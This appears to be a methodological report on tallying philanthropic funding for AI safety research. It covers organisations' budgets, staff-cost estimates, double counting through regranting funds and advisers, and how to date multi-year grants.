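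The compiler must also check what the accounts count as a contribution. On a US tax return, contributions can include government grants (FAR.AI reported none in 2024) and gifts from AI companies. For example, the training organisation MATS lists a non-cash donation in March 2026 on its *Financial Transparency* page, consisting of access to OpenAI's products that MATS values at $120,000. Counting this as philanthropy would add company spending to the total. Fees are easier to spot. FAR.AI explains on its finances page, *We are committed to transparency*, that it charges the organisations that build or shape the most advanced models for consulting, to avoid subsidising private companies.

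Investment income is less clear-cut because it often comes from money that donors gave, but it isn't a new gift, so a total of giving should leave it out. The total should also leave out proceeds from selling shares. Ought, a research non-profit, developed the research assistant Elicit and then turned it into a separate company. A commenter on *ai safety ecosystem research notes* estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its life as a non-profit and had received $8 million in cash for its Elicit shares. If Ought spends that $8 million on new projects, a bottom-up sum that doesn't exclude the sale proceeds will eventually include about $18 million of spending, although donors gave perhaps $10 million.

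### A small sum for 2024

We can try the method on four well-known research organisations: MIRI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. The figures for the last two come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* and *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. All are for calendar year 2024.

| Organisation | Contributions received | Spent | Spent, less other income |
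|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $23.25M | $8.60M | $7.56M |
| METR | $13.60M | $8.23M | $8.20M |
| MIRI | $0.60M | $6.51M | $5.57M |
| Redwood Research | $0.01M | $2.92M | $2.91M |
| Total | $37.46M | $26.27M | $24.24M |

(The total spent differs slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding.)

The four organisations took in $37.5 million and spent $26.3 million, so a total based on gifts would be over 40% higher than one based on spending. The difference comes from FAR.AI and METR, which were saving. MIRI and Redwood were drawing down reserves, and Redwood received less than $10,000 in contributions all year.

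Some of this money went to other organisations. FAR.AI's expenses include $1.46 million in grants to other researchers, and Redwood's include $250,000 passed to a new charity, the Constellation Research Center. If the compiler also lists the recipients, they have to subtract these sums to avoid counting them twice, which reduces the last column's total to about $22.5 million.

Constellation matters more for comparisons between years. Redwood's spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024, partly because Constellation, which Redwood had run as one of its own programmes, moved to a new body with separate accounts. Redwood's 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, records the handover. Redwood had also lost several research staff during 2023, so the handover doesn't explain the whole drop. A compiler who used the same list of organisations in both years would report a fall of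 nearly $10 million at Redwood and miss whatever Constellation spent.

METR has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Six of its staff received about $458,000 between them from related organisations in 2024, on top of what METR paid them. A total that includes METR but not those organisations will be too low by roughly that amount.

Adding one more organisation can change the total much more than these corrections do. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives FLI's 2024 expenses as $17.4 million. Including FLI raises the total spent by two thirds, from $26.3 million to $43.7 million. FLI does a lot of advocacy, which belongs in a wide total but not a narrow one, and it also makes grants, some of which could go to other organisations on the list. A bottom-up sum therefore depends on scope at least as much as a top-down tally does, and its compiler has to decide what to count for every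 organisation.

The latest year these tax listings cover for all five is 2024. Some organisations publish sooner elsewhere. For example, the Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 are already in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

### When there is no budget to look up

If an organisation publishes no budget, a compiler can estimate one from its staff. The usual formula multiplies the number of people working on AI safety by their average salary, then by the ratio of total expenses to wages. The ratio accounts for costs such as payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing.

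McAleese used this method for safety teams at four AI companies in 2023. He had found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood, and chose a multiplier of about two.

| Company | Safety team | Cost per person | Estimated cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20M |
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15M |
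| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5M |

His estimate for all four companies was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The low ends in the table add up to about $12 million and the high ends to over $72 million. The combined range is narrower because his model drew values at random from each company's range, and all four rarely come out very low or very high at once. He also didn't apply the multiplier strictly. Doubling his figure for the median salary at Anthropic, $360,000, would give $720,000 per person, not $600,000.

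The four organisations in the small sum give a rough test of the multiplier, because their real expenses are public.

| Organisation, 2024 | Wages | Wages doubled | Actual expenses | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.3M | $8.6M | $6.5M | 1.5 |
| METR | $4.1M | $8.2M | $8.2M | 2.0 |
| FAR.AI | $2.0M | $4.0M | $8.6M | 4.3 |
| Redwood Research | $0.7M | $1.5M | $2.9M | 3.9 |
| Total | $11.1M | $22.3M | $26.3M | 2.4 |

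Doubling salary costs gives almost exactly the right total for METR, a total a third too high for MIRI, and only about half the true total for FAR.AI and Redwood. FAR.AI spent nearly as much on information technology as on wages. Some of these errors cancel out, so the estimate for the whole group is only 15% too low. Headcount costing is therefore more accurate for a long list of organisations than for any one of them. It also requires real salary figures, which these four had to disclose but most AI companies don't.

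The $32 million doesn't belong in a philanthropic total, however accurate it is, because AI companies pay their safety staff out of investment and revenue, not donations. McAleese estimated what it would cost to fund the same teams if they were non-profits, rather than what the companies spent. He thought the figure was probably too low, since a company such as OpenAI likely spends much more on computing than a non-profit does. His estimate is a sensible way to gauge how much safety work is going on in total, but adding it to his $80 million for 2023 would raise the philanthropic total by 40% with no additional donations.

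The distortion would be larger now. In the March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested with alarm that everyone working on safety at the big AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that flight carried 300 people, at McAleese's $600,000 each they would cost $180 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025.

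In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. At Farquhar's $300,000 per person, those 1,100 people would cost $330 million a year, and at $200,000 they would cost $220 million. FAR.AI, which had 22 employees in 2024, spent about $325,000 per employee, excluding its grants to others. But it uses a lot of computing, and a small policy group would probably spend less per employee.

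These figures show little more than the order of magnitude. The headcount includes people at AI companies, so the philanthropic part must be smaller. For organisations that also do other work, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff to count, and he conceded to a reader that some guesses were too high. Another reader thought the whole count was probably much too low.

### Who is missing from the accounts?

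Independent researchers are the most obvious omission from a total built this way. Someone who lives on a small grant for a year publishes no accounts and appears on no list of organisations. Each costs little to fund, but there are many of them, including some recipients of BlueDot Impact's small grants.

University groups cost more, and their spending is almost as hard to find, because a university's accounts cover the whole institution. McAleese mentions an $11 million grant over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but the university's published totals don't show how much the centre spent in any one of those years. Farquhar instead started from FLI's list of grants and guessed when the academics spent them, so his study was partly a top-down tally. Most compilers would have to do something similar for universities and individuals, and then check that they hadn't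 counted the same money again in an organisation's budget.

New organisations often begin inside another charity, a "fiscal sponsor", which receives donations and pays bills on their behalf. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, which few people would think to look up when searching for AI safety funding. MATS was already running in 2023 under its own sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but the only filing it lists for that year is a Form 990-N, which is for US charities with very little income and contains no budget. A compiler could wrongly conclude from this that MATS barely existed in 2023. The sponsor's accounts help only if they report each project separately.

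These gaps all lower the total, so a bottom-up sum is likely to be too low unless the compiler fills them with estimates or forgets to remove other income. They also affect some kinds of work more than others. The sum will include an established US non-profit with its own tax return, but probably not a new group abroad or a student working alone.

### Has anyone done it for the whole field?

The compiler who told Rubens's readers how hard the data were to get had raised the idea of adding up organisations' budgets in both editions of an earlier series on effective altruism funding. He still hoped to do it properly, given enough time and data. He would have had to find accounts for hundreds of groups, decide how much of each group's work counts, and write to those that publish nothing. *Historical EA funding data* also covers every cause in effective altruism, so the list of groups is much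 longer than one for AI safety alone.

The most ambitious attempt for AI safety seems to be a project for MATS in spring 2026, described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). The researcher spent several weeks trying to find every organisation in the field, including those that work on policy or training, and to find or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. The researcher worked almost entirely from public information, so presumably estimated spending from headcount where there were no accounts. The post gives no total; the researcher left that to MATS, which was expected to publish a formal report later in the year.

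Even a complete sum from that project would soon be out of date. The researcher called it a snapshot from just before a "flood of 2026 funding", most of which will not appear as spending until the recipients have hired people to use it.

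## How can money that passes through several funders be counted once?

Netting prevents money from being counted twice when one funder passes it to another, but the compiler must first decide where in the chain to count it.

Suppose donor A gives $100, of which $80 goes to organisations that do the work and $20 to a regranting fund, B. Fund B raises another $20 from individuals, grants $36 and spends $4 on staff.

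| Method | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add every grant that A and B make | $100 + $36 | $136 |
| Count at the last grant, when money reaches an organisation that does the work | $80 + $36 | $116 |
| Count at the source, when money leaves the original donors | $100 + $20 | $120 |

The $136 total is wrong whichever question is being asked, because donors gave only $120. The other two totals are both right, and they differ by the $4 of donors' money that B spent on staff instead of passing on to projects.

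Counting at the last grant suits questions about the work, such as how much money reached technical research or how large a typical grant is. This total is also the one to compare with a bottom-up sum, although a compiler who lists B as a separate organisation will include the $4 there and get $120 after all. Counting at the source suits questions about donors, such as how neglected AI safety is or how much of it depends on one couple, because it includes everything philanthropists gave, even what they gave towards choosing grants.

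In practice, most compilers count money at the last grant, because that requires only lists of grants. To count it at the source, they would also need to know who gave to each intermediate fund, and how much.

Staff costs alone create only a small gap between the two totals, but the gap is much wider when a fund holds on to its money. If B had made only $10 of grants and kept $26 for later, the last-grant total would fall to $90 while the source total stayed at $120.

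Source counting includes the salaries of B's staff, because gifts from A and the individuals paid for them, but it leaves out the salaries of any staff that A employs directly. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety. Neither total includes their salaries, although they do much the same job as fund B's staff.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a real example of fund B. According to McAleese, about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. EA Funds put Open Philanthropy's share at about 45% in its *April 2023* payout report. McAleese included the LTFF's own grants in his total and left out Open Philanthropy's gifts to it, so he counted the money at the last grant.

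McAleese puts the 2023 transfer to the LTFF at $3.1 million, which is hard to confirm. Good Ventures lists a $3.15 million award to EA Funds, apparently from February of that year. Of this, $150,000 was for operating costs, and the LTFF shared the rest with the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Good Ventures also lists $3.37 million in *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* and $5.03 million in its December 2023 counterpart, again for both funds and their running costs. The three awards total $11.5 million, but Good Ventures doesn't publish how the money was divided between the funds. If McAleese's figure is the February award, it overstates the LTFF's share of that award and omits whatever the LTFF got from the other two.

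The possible error is limited. A dollar can be counted a second time only once the LTFF grants it, and McAleese counted only $4.3 million of the LTFF's 2023 grants as AI safety. Even if all of that had originally come from Open Philanthropy and he had subtracted none of it, the double-counted amount would have been just over 5% of his $80 million total.

A compiler can also subtract too much. Good Ventures files these awards under growing the effective altruism community, not under AI, so a total that starts from only Open Philanthropy's AI grants never included the LTFF money. In the invented example, subtracting it anyway is like starting from A's $80 and still taking off B's $20, which gives $96 instead of $116.

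The LTFF also had institutional donors other than Open Philanthropy. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $564,000 for it, and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended another $197,659. McAleese mentions removing only Open Philanthropy's grants, so he may have counted this money twice, which would be about 1% of his total.

### Lightspeed Grants inside SFF's total

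Jaan Tallinn, the primary funder named in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, was also SFF's largest, and he asked SFF to include Lightspeed's grants in its announcement for the second half of 2023. The total that SFF announced has three parts:

| SFF's announced total, second half of 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.62M |
| SFF's own recommendation process | $9.16M |
| Money already given, beyond what the process recommended | $2.51M |
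| Total | $21.29M |

A compiler with one row for SFF and another for Lightspeed would count $9.62 million twice and get a total of $30.9 million. Looking for transfers between funders wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the money never moved between the two programmes. SFF had only announced it on Lightspeed's behalf.

Single rows in SFF's list can mislead in the same way. The row for the training programme MATS, listed under an older name, shows three sums: $297,818 from Lightspeed, $48,000 from SFF's main process and an $885,000 "speculation grant", a fast grant that SFF makes before a round is over. These add up to $1.23 million, but MATS was due only $885,000, because under SFF's rule a larger speculation grant "subsumed" the recommendations that came after it.

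About $1.5 million of the recommendations listed in that round came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rather than Tallinn, and FLI has its own row in many tallies. SFF hadn't split the previous round by donor, so a reader of *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023) suggested working out the split by comparing SFF's list with the lists that FLI and Tallinn publish themselves. Adding the three lists together would count the same gifts twice.

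The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since made this much easier by listing each donor's amount separately for its 2026 round. For Epoch AI, for example, it lists $104,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $542,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. A compiler can add the two amounts for a total based on the last grant, or assign each to its donor for a total based on the original source.

### Platforms and shared rounds

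When the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes a grant through Manifund's platform, both organisations can report it, with the same recipient and amount. A compiler could delete it from either list, but deleting it from Manifund's is better, because AISTOF's 2025 figure is only an estimate and a particular grant is hard to remove from an estimate. The overlap is small, $1.75 million in 2025.

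Lightcone Commons is more complicated because donors and regranting funds pay into it side by side. The tentative list of funders for its first round, in *Lightcone Commons*, was:

- Tallinn, $10 million, on condition that others put in $10 million
- Moskovitz, about $5 million
- two anonymous donors, at least $5 million between them
- the LTFF, about $2 million
- the ARM Fund, a spin-off of the LTFF, about $2 million

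That makes about $24 million, near the top of the $15–25 million the organisers expected to give out. If some of the LTFF's $2 million was left over from Open Philanthropy's December 2023 award, the same dollars would appear in Open Philanthropy's list for 2023 and in the LTFF's and Lightcone Commons' lists for 2026. A compiler who followed McAleese and subtracted only Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF would still count those dollars twice.

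### Chains that include governments and companies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Last-grant counting doesn't work here because the last funder in the chain is a government agency. Only $5 million of the NSF's grants belongs in a philanthropic total. If the compiler has already counted that $5 million from Open Philanthropy's database, the NSF programme adds nothing to the total.

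McAleese put the NSF's $10 million for 2023 in his separate list of other sources. Adding that list to his main total brings in roughly $7.5 million of government money and may count $2.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money twice, assuming its contribution was spread evenly over the two years.

The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, mixes philanthropy with company money. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, alongside Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations, but doesn't give the amount from each. Leaving the fund out of a total probably omits the Packard and McGovern gifts, since neither foundation is on the usual list of AI safety funders. Including it adds company money and may count the gifts from Tallinn and Schmidt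 Sciences twice. I'd leave it out of a philanthropic total and mention it in a note, though neither option is fully accurate.

Farquhar found a longer chain in his count for AI Impacts. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI, which passed it on to SAIRC, a research centre for AI strategy. Farquhar listed SAIRC as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute rather than of FLI. That is the right choice for a sum of budgets, which should count money at the organisation that does the work. Even so, he warned that he might have counted some money twice because there was so much regranting in the field. The field was still small enough that missing one chain could have noticeably changed the total.

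### What defeats simple netting

Netting gets harder when a single grant contains several donors' money. Suppose fund B pools everything it receives, so that A paid for half of every grant B makes. A compiler who wants to remove the repeat could do any of these:

- take A's $20 gift to B out of A's list, which leaves $80 + $36 = $116
- take A's half out of each of B's grants, which leaves $100 + $18 = $118
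- delete every B grant that contains any of A's money, which leaves $100 + $0 = $100

The $118 total counts A's money at the source and the individuals' money at the last grant. Mixing the two methods is a bit untidy but does no great harm. The $100 total is wrong because it omits the individuals' $20.

Two compilers of effective altruism funding data removed the duplicates from different lists. Tyler Maule, in the original *Historical EA funding data*, took Open Philanthropy's money out of the figures for GiveWell, the global health charity evaluator. When Jacco Rubens updated the series, he took the duplicates out of Open Philanthropy's list instead. Rubens thought Maule had deleted every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy among its donors, which would lose the other donors' money, as in the last line above. But Maule wrote that he had excluded the funds that Open Philanthropy directed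 through GiveWell, which could mean only Open Philanthropy's share. Their totals differ for several other reasons, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from how they removed duplicates.

Rubens's side, the donor's list, is the safer one to remove money from if the regranting fund's own list is complete, because the whole grant stays in the total no matter who paid for it. If the fund's list is months behind, the compiler removes money that the fund's list doesn't yet include.

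Dates can also hide double counting, even when both lists are complete. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) records an award of $7.78 million over two years, dated February 2022, for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund to regrant. Researchers would have received some of that money in 2023 or later, so a compiler who looks for matching entries within a single year will miss those repeats. Removing every gift to a regranting fund, whatever the year, avoids this, but the money then counts in the year of the onward grant rather than the year the donor gave it.

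BlueDot Impact's large grant from Coefficient Giving is dated 2025, but BlueDot did most of its own regranting in 2026. A total for 2025 alone would therefore include almost no double counting to subtract, while a total for both years could count several million dollars twice.

Funders don't all use the same reporting year, either. Maule found about $400 million of global health giving for 2021, while GiveWell reported directing over $500 million, including money from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. GiveWell's reporting year ran to the end of January 2022, and Open Philanthropy recorded $26 million of global health grants that month, which would explain about a quarter of the gap. Maule suspected the rest was money Open Philanthropy had firmly committed in 2021 but recorded months later.

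A gift can also pass through an organisation that is itself known as a funder. In 2023 SFF recommended $769,000 of FLI's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, with the donor network Founders Pledge as the receiving charity. FLI and SFF could both report that gift as theirs. If Founders Pledge also counted it as money moved, the same gift would appear under three funders' names.

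### When two advisers report the same gift

Advised money is the hardest kind to count only once, because no money moves between the advisers. A donor might ask both Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy about a research group, then send the group $1 million directly. Both advisers could honestly report directing that $1 million.

Double counting is a realistic worry. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2024 *Request for proposals* for AI governance work that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in its recommendations, and that it was typically not their only adviser. It expected them to give over $50 million to the area that year, and thought that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk from AI was probably under $200 million a year. If both guesses were right, over a quarter of the money came from donors who typically had more than one adviser.

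The $50 million is the total those donors gave, not the amount Open Philanthropy directed. The donors didn't act on most of its recommendations, so the amount that both advisers claimed must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Longview has published the list of gifts that would show how much it was.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also advises outside donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond the $34.92 million that SFF expected Tallinn to pay. SFF rightly leaves these grants out of its own total, but a donor who followed one of the recommendations might also be a Longview client.

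The same thing happens across effective altruism. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) describes more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities, raise money for them or, in many cases, do both. When a national fundraising group sends its donors' money to GiveWell, both can report having moved it. A reader of Rubens's post made this point when someone suggested adding those groups to the series.

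### How foreign aid statistics deal with it

Governments have had this problem for decades, because they give a lot of their foreign aid through bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations agencies. The OECD, which compiles the official figures, counts a government's general contribution to one of these bodies as aid when the government makes it, and doesn't add the body's later spending to the donors' total. If a government gives an agency money for a particular project or country, the OECD counts it as the government's own direct aid, with the agency as the channel. The OECD also estimates each government's share of what these bodies spend, based on its general contributions.

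A compiler of AI safety funding could copy this fairly easily. Open Philanthropy's general support for the LTFF would count when Open Philanthropy paid it. A donor's gift through Manifund to a named project would count as the donor's own. For Lightcone Commons, about $20 million of the planned $24 million would count as new giving. The $4 million from the LTFF and the ARM Fund would already have counted when people donated to those funds, possibly years earlier.

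The rule would change the breakdown by donor more than the total. Open Philanthropy would get credit for 40–45% of the LTFF's grants in 2022, and the fund's many small donors for most of the rest. The rule only works if every regranting fund publishes its income by donor each year. EA Funds published a breakdown for 2022, but AISTOF has not published one.

### Do the repeats change the total?

Manifund judged in the first edition of its bulletin, in July 2026, that counting some money in more than one row wouldn't change the overall picture much. We can test that with the 2025 figures in the table of main funders near the start of this report, which add up to about $573 million.

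Three of those rows, AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF, are regranting funds or platforms that rely on other people's donations. FLI also makes grants, but probably from a cryptocurrency gift it received in 2021, which no other row includes. The table below assumes, unrealistically, that every dollar in the listed rows was already counted elsewhere.

| Rows that might repeat other rows, 2025 | Amount | Share of $573M |
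|---|---|---|
| AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF | $22M | 4% |
| Longview | $60M | 10% |
| All four | $82M | 14% |

Manifund was right about regranting. The three funds are too small to distort the total by more than 4%, and the only identified overlap is AISTOF's $1.75 million, or 0.3% of the total. This margin of error is likely to grow, since a single $24 million round of Lightcone Commons exceeds the three funds' combined giving in 2025. But Coefficient's commitments have grown even faster.

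Advised money could cause more double counting, but the amount is limited too. The overlap between Coefficient and Longview can't exceed the $60 million that Longview, the smaller of the two, reports. It is probably far less, because a gift is counted twice only if it also appears in the public grant lists that Manifund used for Coefficient, and most of the money in those lists is likely to be Good Ventures' own.

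Repeats can make up a much larger share of the total in a field with more regranting. CEARCH, a research group, found $419 million of funding between 2021 and 2023 for building the effective altruism movement and similar indirect work. It listed GiveWell and EA Funds as separate funders, but noted that both received money from Open Philanthropy. Based on its figures, the two together gave at most about $86 million. If all of that came from Open Philanthropy and nobody had subtracted the overlap, about a fifth of the total would be repeats.

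Even in AI safety, the repeats matter more to someone who wants to know where the money comes from. Without Coefficient, the 2025 rows add up to only $164 million, and the four in the table make up half of that, $82 million. In the extreme case where all $82 million came from Coefficient, its share of the field's funding would rise from 71% to 83%.

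## In which year does a multi-year grant count?

After removing duplicate grants, a compiler has to assign each remaining grant to a year, but many of the largest grants cover several years. Compilers can use any of three rules, and the resulting totals measure different things.

| Rule | Question it answers | What the compiler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Book the whole grant when the funder approves it | How much did funders decide to give this year? | Date and amount |
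| Book each payment when the funder makes it | How much money left funders' accounts this year? | Payment schedule |
| Spread the grant evenly over its term | How much support could organisations plan on this year? | Date, amount and term |

Most tallies book the whole grant on approval, largely because grant databases supply a date and an amount and not much else. Payment schedules are rarely public, although the tax return of a US private foundation, Form 990-PF, lists the grants it paid separately from those it approved for later. Spreading is a rough substitute for knowing when the recipient spent the money. (Farquhar's schedule for academic grants, with nothing spent in the award year, was a more careful version of it.)

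For a one-year grant that starts in January, the choice hardly matters. In 2026 it matters a great deal.

### Three grants from 2026

Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, announced $50 million over two years from the same funder.

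| Recipient | Committed | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | $22.7M |
| Redwood Research | over $70M | 2 years | $35M |
| Kairos | $50M | 2 years | $25M |
| Total | about $188M | | about $83M |

So a compiler can put either $188 million or $83 million into a total for these three grants. Even the $83 million is a rate for a full twelve months, and the grants came late in the year. Suppose that all three run from 1 October 2026 and that Coefficient pays them in equal yearly instalments, each October. (Epoch has a public entry for that month, but the dates for the other two are a guess.)

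| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant on approval | $188M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payments | $83M | $83M | $23M | $0 |
| Spread month by month | $21M | $83M | $68M | $17M |

(Rounding makes the lower rows add up to slightly more than $188 million.)

For 2026 the largest figure is nine times the smallest, and by 2028 the order has reversed.

Epoch AI's *Funders* supports the guess about instalments. It lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient for October 2026. Three times that is $68.2 million, so it is very probably the first of three yearly payments, though Epoch doesn't label it as one. Coefficient's announcement and Epoch's list therefore differ by about $45 million, though both may be correct.

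Even when a grant is spread over several years, the amount counted for each year may still be much more than the group spends. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its new grant averages $35 million a year, twelve times as much. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its grant, and it hopes to have 18 by the end of the year. If all 18 earned $270,000, the top of its advertised range, wages would come to $4.9 million a year. Doubling that to cover other costs, as McAleese did for the AI companies, gives just under $10 million a year, while the grant averages $25 million a year.

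That multiplier is surely too low for Kairos, which funds university groups, runs workshops and plans to incubate new organisations. But Kairos is still advertising for the heads of its new teams, so it will probably spend less in the first year than in the second.

### Finding the date and the term

Even the date of a grant can be unclear. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a two-year award of $4,132,488 in February 2025. Epoch lists a grant of exactly that amount from the same funder but dates it April 2024, and neither source explains the difference.

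A compiler who counts whole grants in a single year will put the $4.1 million in 2024 or 2025, depending on whose list they use. Spreading the grant over several years reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it, since 2024 then gets either about $1.5 million or nothing. Merging the two lists is worse, because software that looks for duplicates with the same recipient, amount and year will miss this pair, and the total will include the grant twice.

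A grant's length is harder to collect than its date. In the Good Ventures record, the award date and amount have their own fields, but the two-year term appears only in the description. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* copies an entry from the funder's database for a $28,675,000 grant to FAR.AI in September 2025, and its term, "over three years", likewise appears only in the notes. Anyone who exports the columns and ignores the text will count multi-year grants in full in the year they were approved, even if they didn't mean to.

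The FAR.AI grant makes up most of the 2025 commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Spread over three years from September 2025, it adds $3.2 million to the 2025 total and $9.6 million to each full year after that. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in total in 2024, so the grant would cover slightly more than that each year.

Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact in 2025 was also for three years. The two grants total $54 million, about 15% of the $351 million that Coefficient committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (assuming that figure includes both). One full year's share of the two grants, a third of their total, is $18 million.

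The problem long predates the current boom. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Spread evenly, that is $2.2 million a year, but McAleese's chart puts all of it in 2021. His totals for the field rose by about $13 million a year on average, so this one grant could create most of a normal year's growth in 2021 and an equally large apparent fall in 2022. A series that began in 2022 would miss the grant completely, even though CHAI had yet to receive most of the money.

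If the terms are missing, a compiler can smooth the totals instead. McAleese tried this with a moving average that gives the current year a weight of 0.4 and the previous year's average a weight of 0.6. Applied to the CHAI grant alone, it gives:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant on approval | $11.0M | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spread over five years | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M |
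| Smoothed | $4.4M | $2.6M | $1.6M | $1.0M | $0.6M |

Smoothing removes the spike and needs no information about the grant. But it spreads every grant in the same way, so it keeps counting part of a one-year grant for years after the recipient has spent the money.

### What happens to growth rates

Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year.

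Much of the rise comes from a few very large decisions. August 2026 alone accounts for $352 million. Of all the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million to a new alignment research group called Resolution, nearly equals the entire 2024 figure. It probably isn't part of the August sum, since Pirate Wires (2026) reported it in the second week of July.

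To see what spreading does to the series, suppose that every grant lasts three years and that a third of it belongs to the year of approval. Then:

**spread total = (this year's commitments + last year's + those of the year before) ÷ 3**

If expected commitments for 2026 are exactly $1 billion, this gives ($1,000M + $351M + $168M) ÷ 3, or $506 million for the year, about half the headline figure.

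Spreading multi-year grants over their terms can change a year's total without changing the growth rate. If commitments doubled every year, the spread total would also double every year, while staying at 58% of the commitment total. The two growth rates differ when growth in commitments speeds up or slows down, or when a funder starts making longer grants.

The table extends Coefficient's series with two hypothetical scenarios, neither a forecast. Commitments stay at $1 billion a year in one and fall to $500 million a year in the other.

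| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments stay level | $1,000M | $1,000M | $1,000M |
| Spread total | $506M | $784M | $1,000M |
| Commitments halve | $1,000M | $500M | $500M |
| Spread total | $506M | $617M | $667M |

The support that organisations can plan on still doubles in two years if commitments stay level, and it keeps rising through 2028 if they halve. In the second case, someone tracking approvals would report a collapse while grantees were still hiring. The lag has the opposite effect during a boom, so commitments may exceed spending for several years.

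A switch to longer grants can make funding appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose a funder gives ten groups $1 million each every year, then switches to three-year grants of $3 million. Its commitments jump from $10 million to $30 million and then fall to zero for two years, while each group still receives $1 million a year.

In Epoch AI's case, there has been a real increase. Epoch lists $25.1 million in grants from Coefficient between June 2022 and July 2026, or about $6 million a year. The renewal is worth nearly four times that per year, and Coefficient describes Epoch as roughly tripling its capacity.

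A chart of Coefficient's grants to Epoch could still exaggerate the increase. The grants on Epoch's list total $8.6 million for 2025 and $26.1 million for 2026, a threefold rise. If the compiler counts the full $68 million instead of the October instalment, the 2026 total becomes $71.3 million, over eight times the 2025 total. If the compiler also moves the disputed $4.1 million grant to 2025, the year Good Ventures gives for it, the rise is less than sixfold.

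Commitments are the right series for judging whether donors are becoming more generous, and the billion dollars is significant by that measure. A claim that the field is three times as large as last year should be based at least on a total that spreads each grant over the years it covers, and preferably on the recipients' accounts.

### When accountants book a pledge

Under US accounting rules, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets, the year in which a recipient records a grant depends on whether the funder's promise is conditional.

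If a foundation unconditionally promises $68 million over three years, the recipient immediately records all of it as income, and the foundation records all of it as an expense and the unpaid part as a debt. Both discount the later instalments slightly, because a dollar due in two years is worth less than a dollar today. At 5% a year, three equal annual payments totalling $68 million, the first made immediately, would be recorded as about $65 million.

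A promise is conditional if the recipient must meet a requirement, such as raising matching money, and the funder doesn't have to pay (or can take the money back) if the recipient fails. Neither side records a conditional promise until the recipient has met the condition. If the funder pays before then, the recipient records the money as a debt, since it might have to pay it back.

Restricting how or when a gift can be used doesn't make it conditional. If a donor gives money only for research on AI models' internal workings, or only for use in 2028, the recipient still records it as income immediately, but reports it separately from money that it can use freely. Routine paperwork, such as a yearly report to the funder, doesn't normally make a promise conditional either.

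Coefficient's headline figure for Resolution's grant is $160 million. Resolution describes this as a $108 million base plus $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing it needs. If, in the accounting sense, the base is unconditional and the $52 million is conditional, Resolution would record about $108 million in 2026, before any reduction for later instalments. It would record the rest in later years if it met the conditions.

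Spreading this grant over several years doesn't help much, because neither side has announced how long it runs. The base would be $54 million a year over two years, or $27 million a year over four. It also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so some of the money could appear again in another organisation's accounts.

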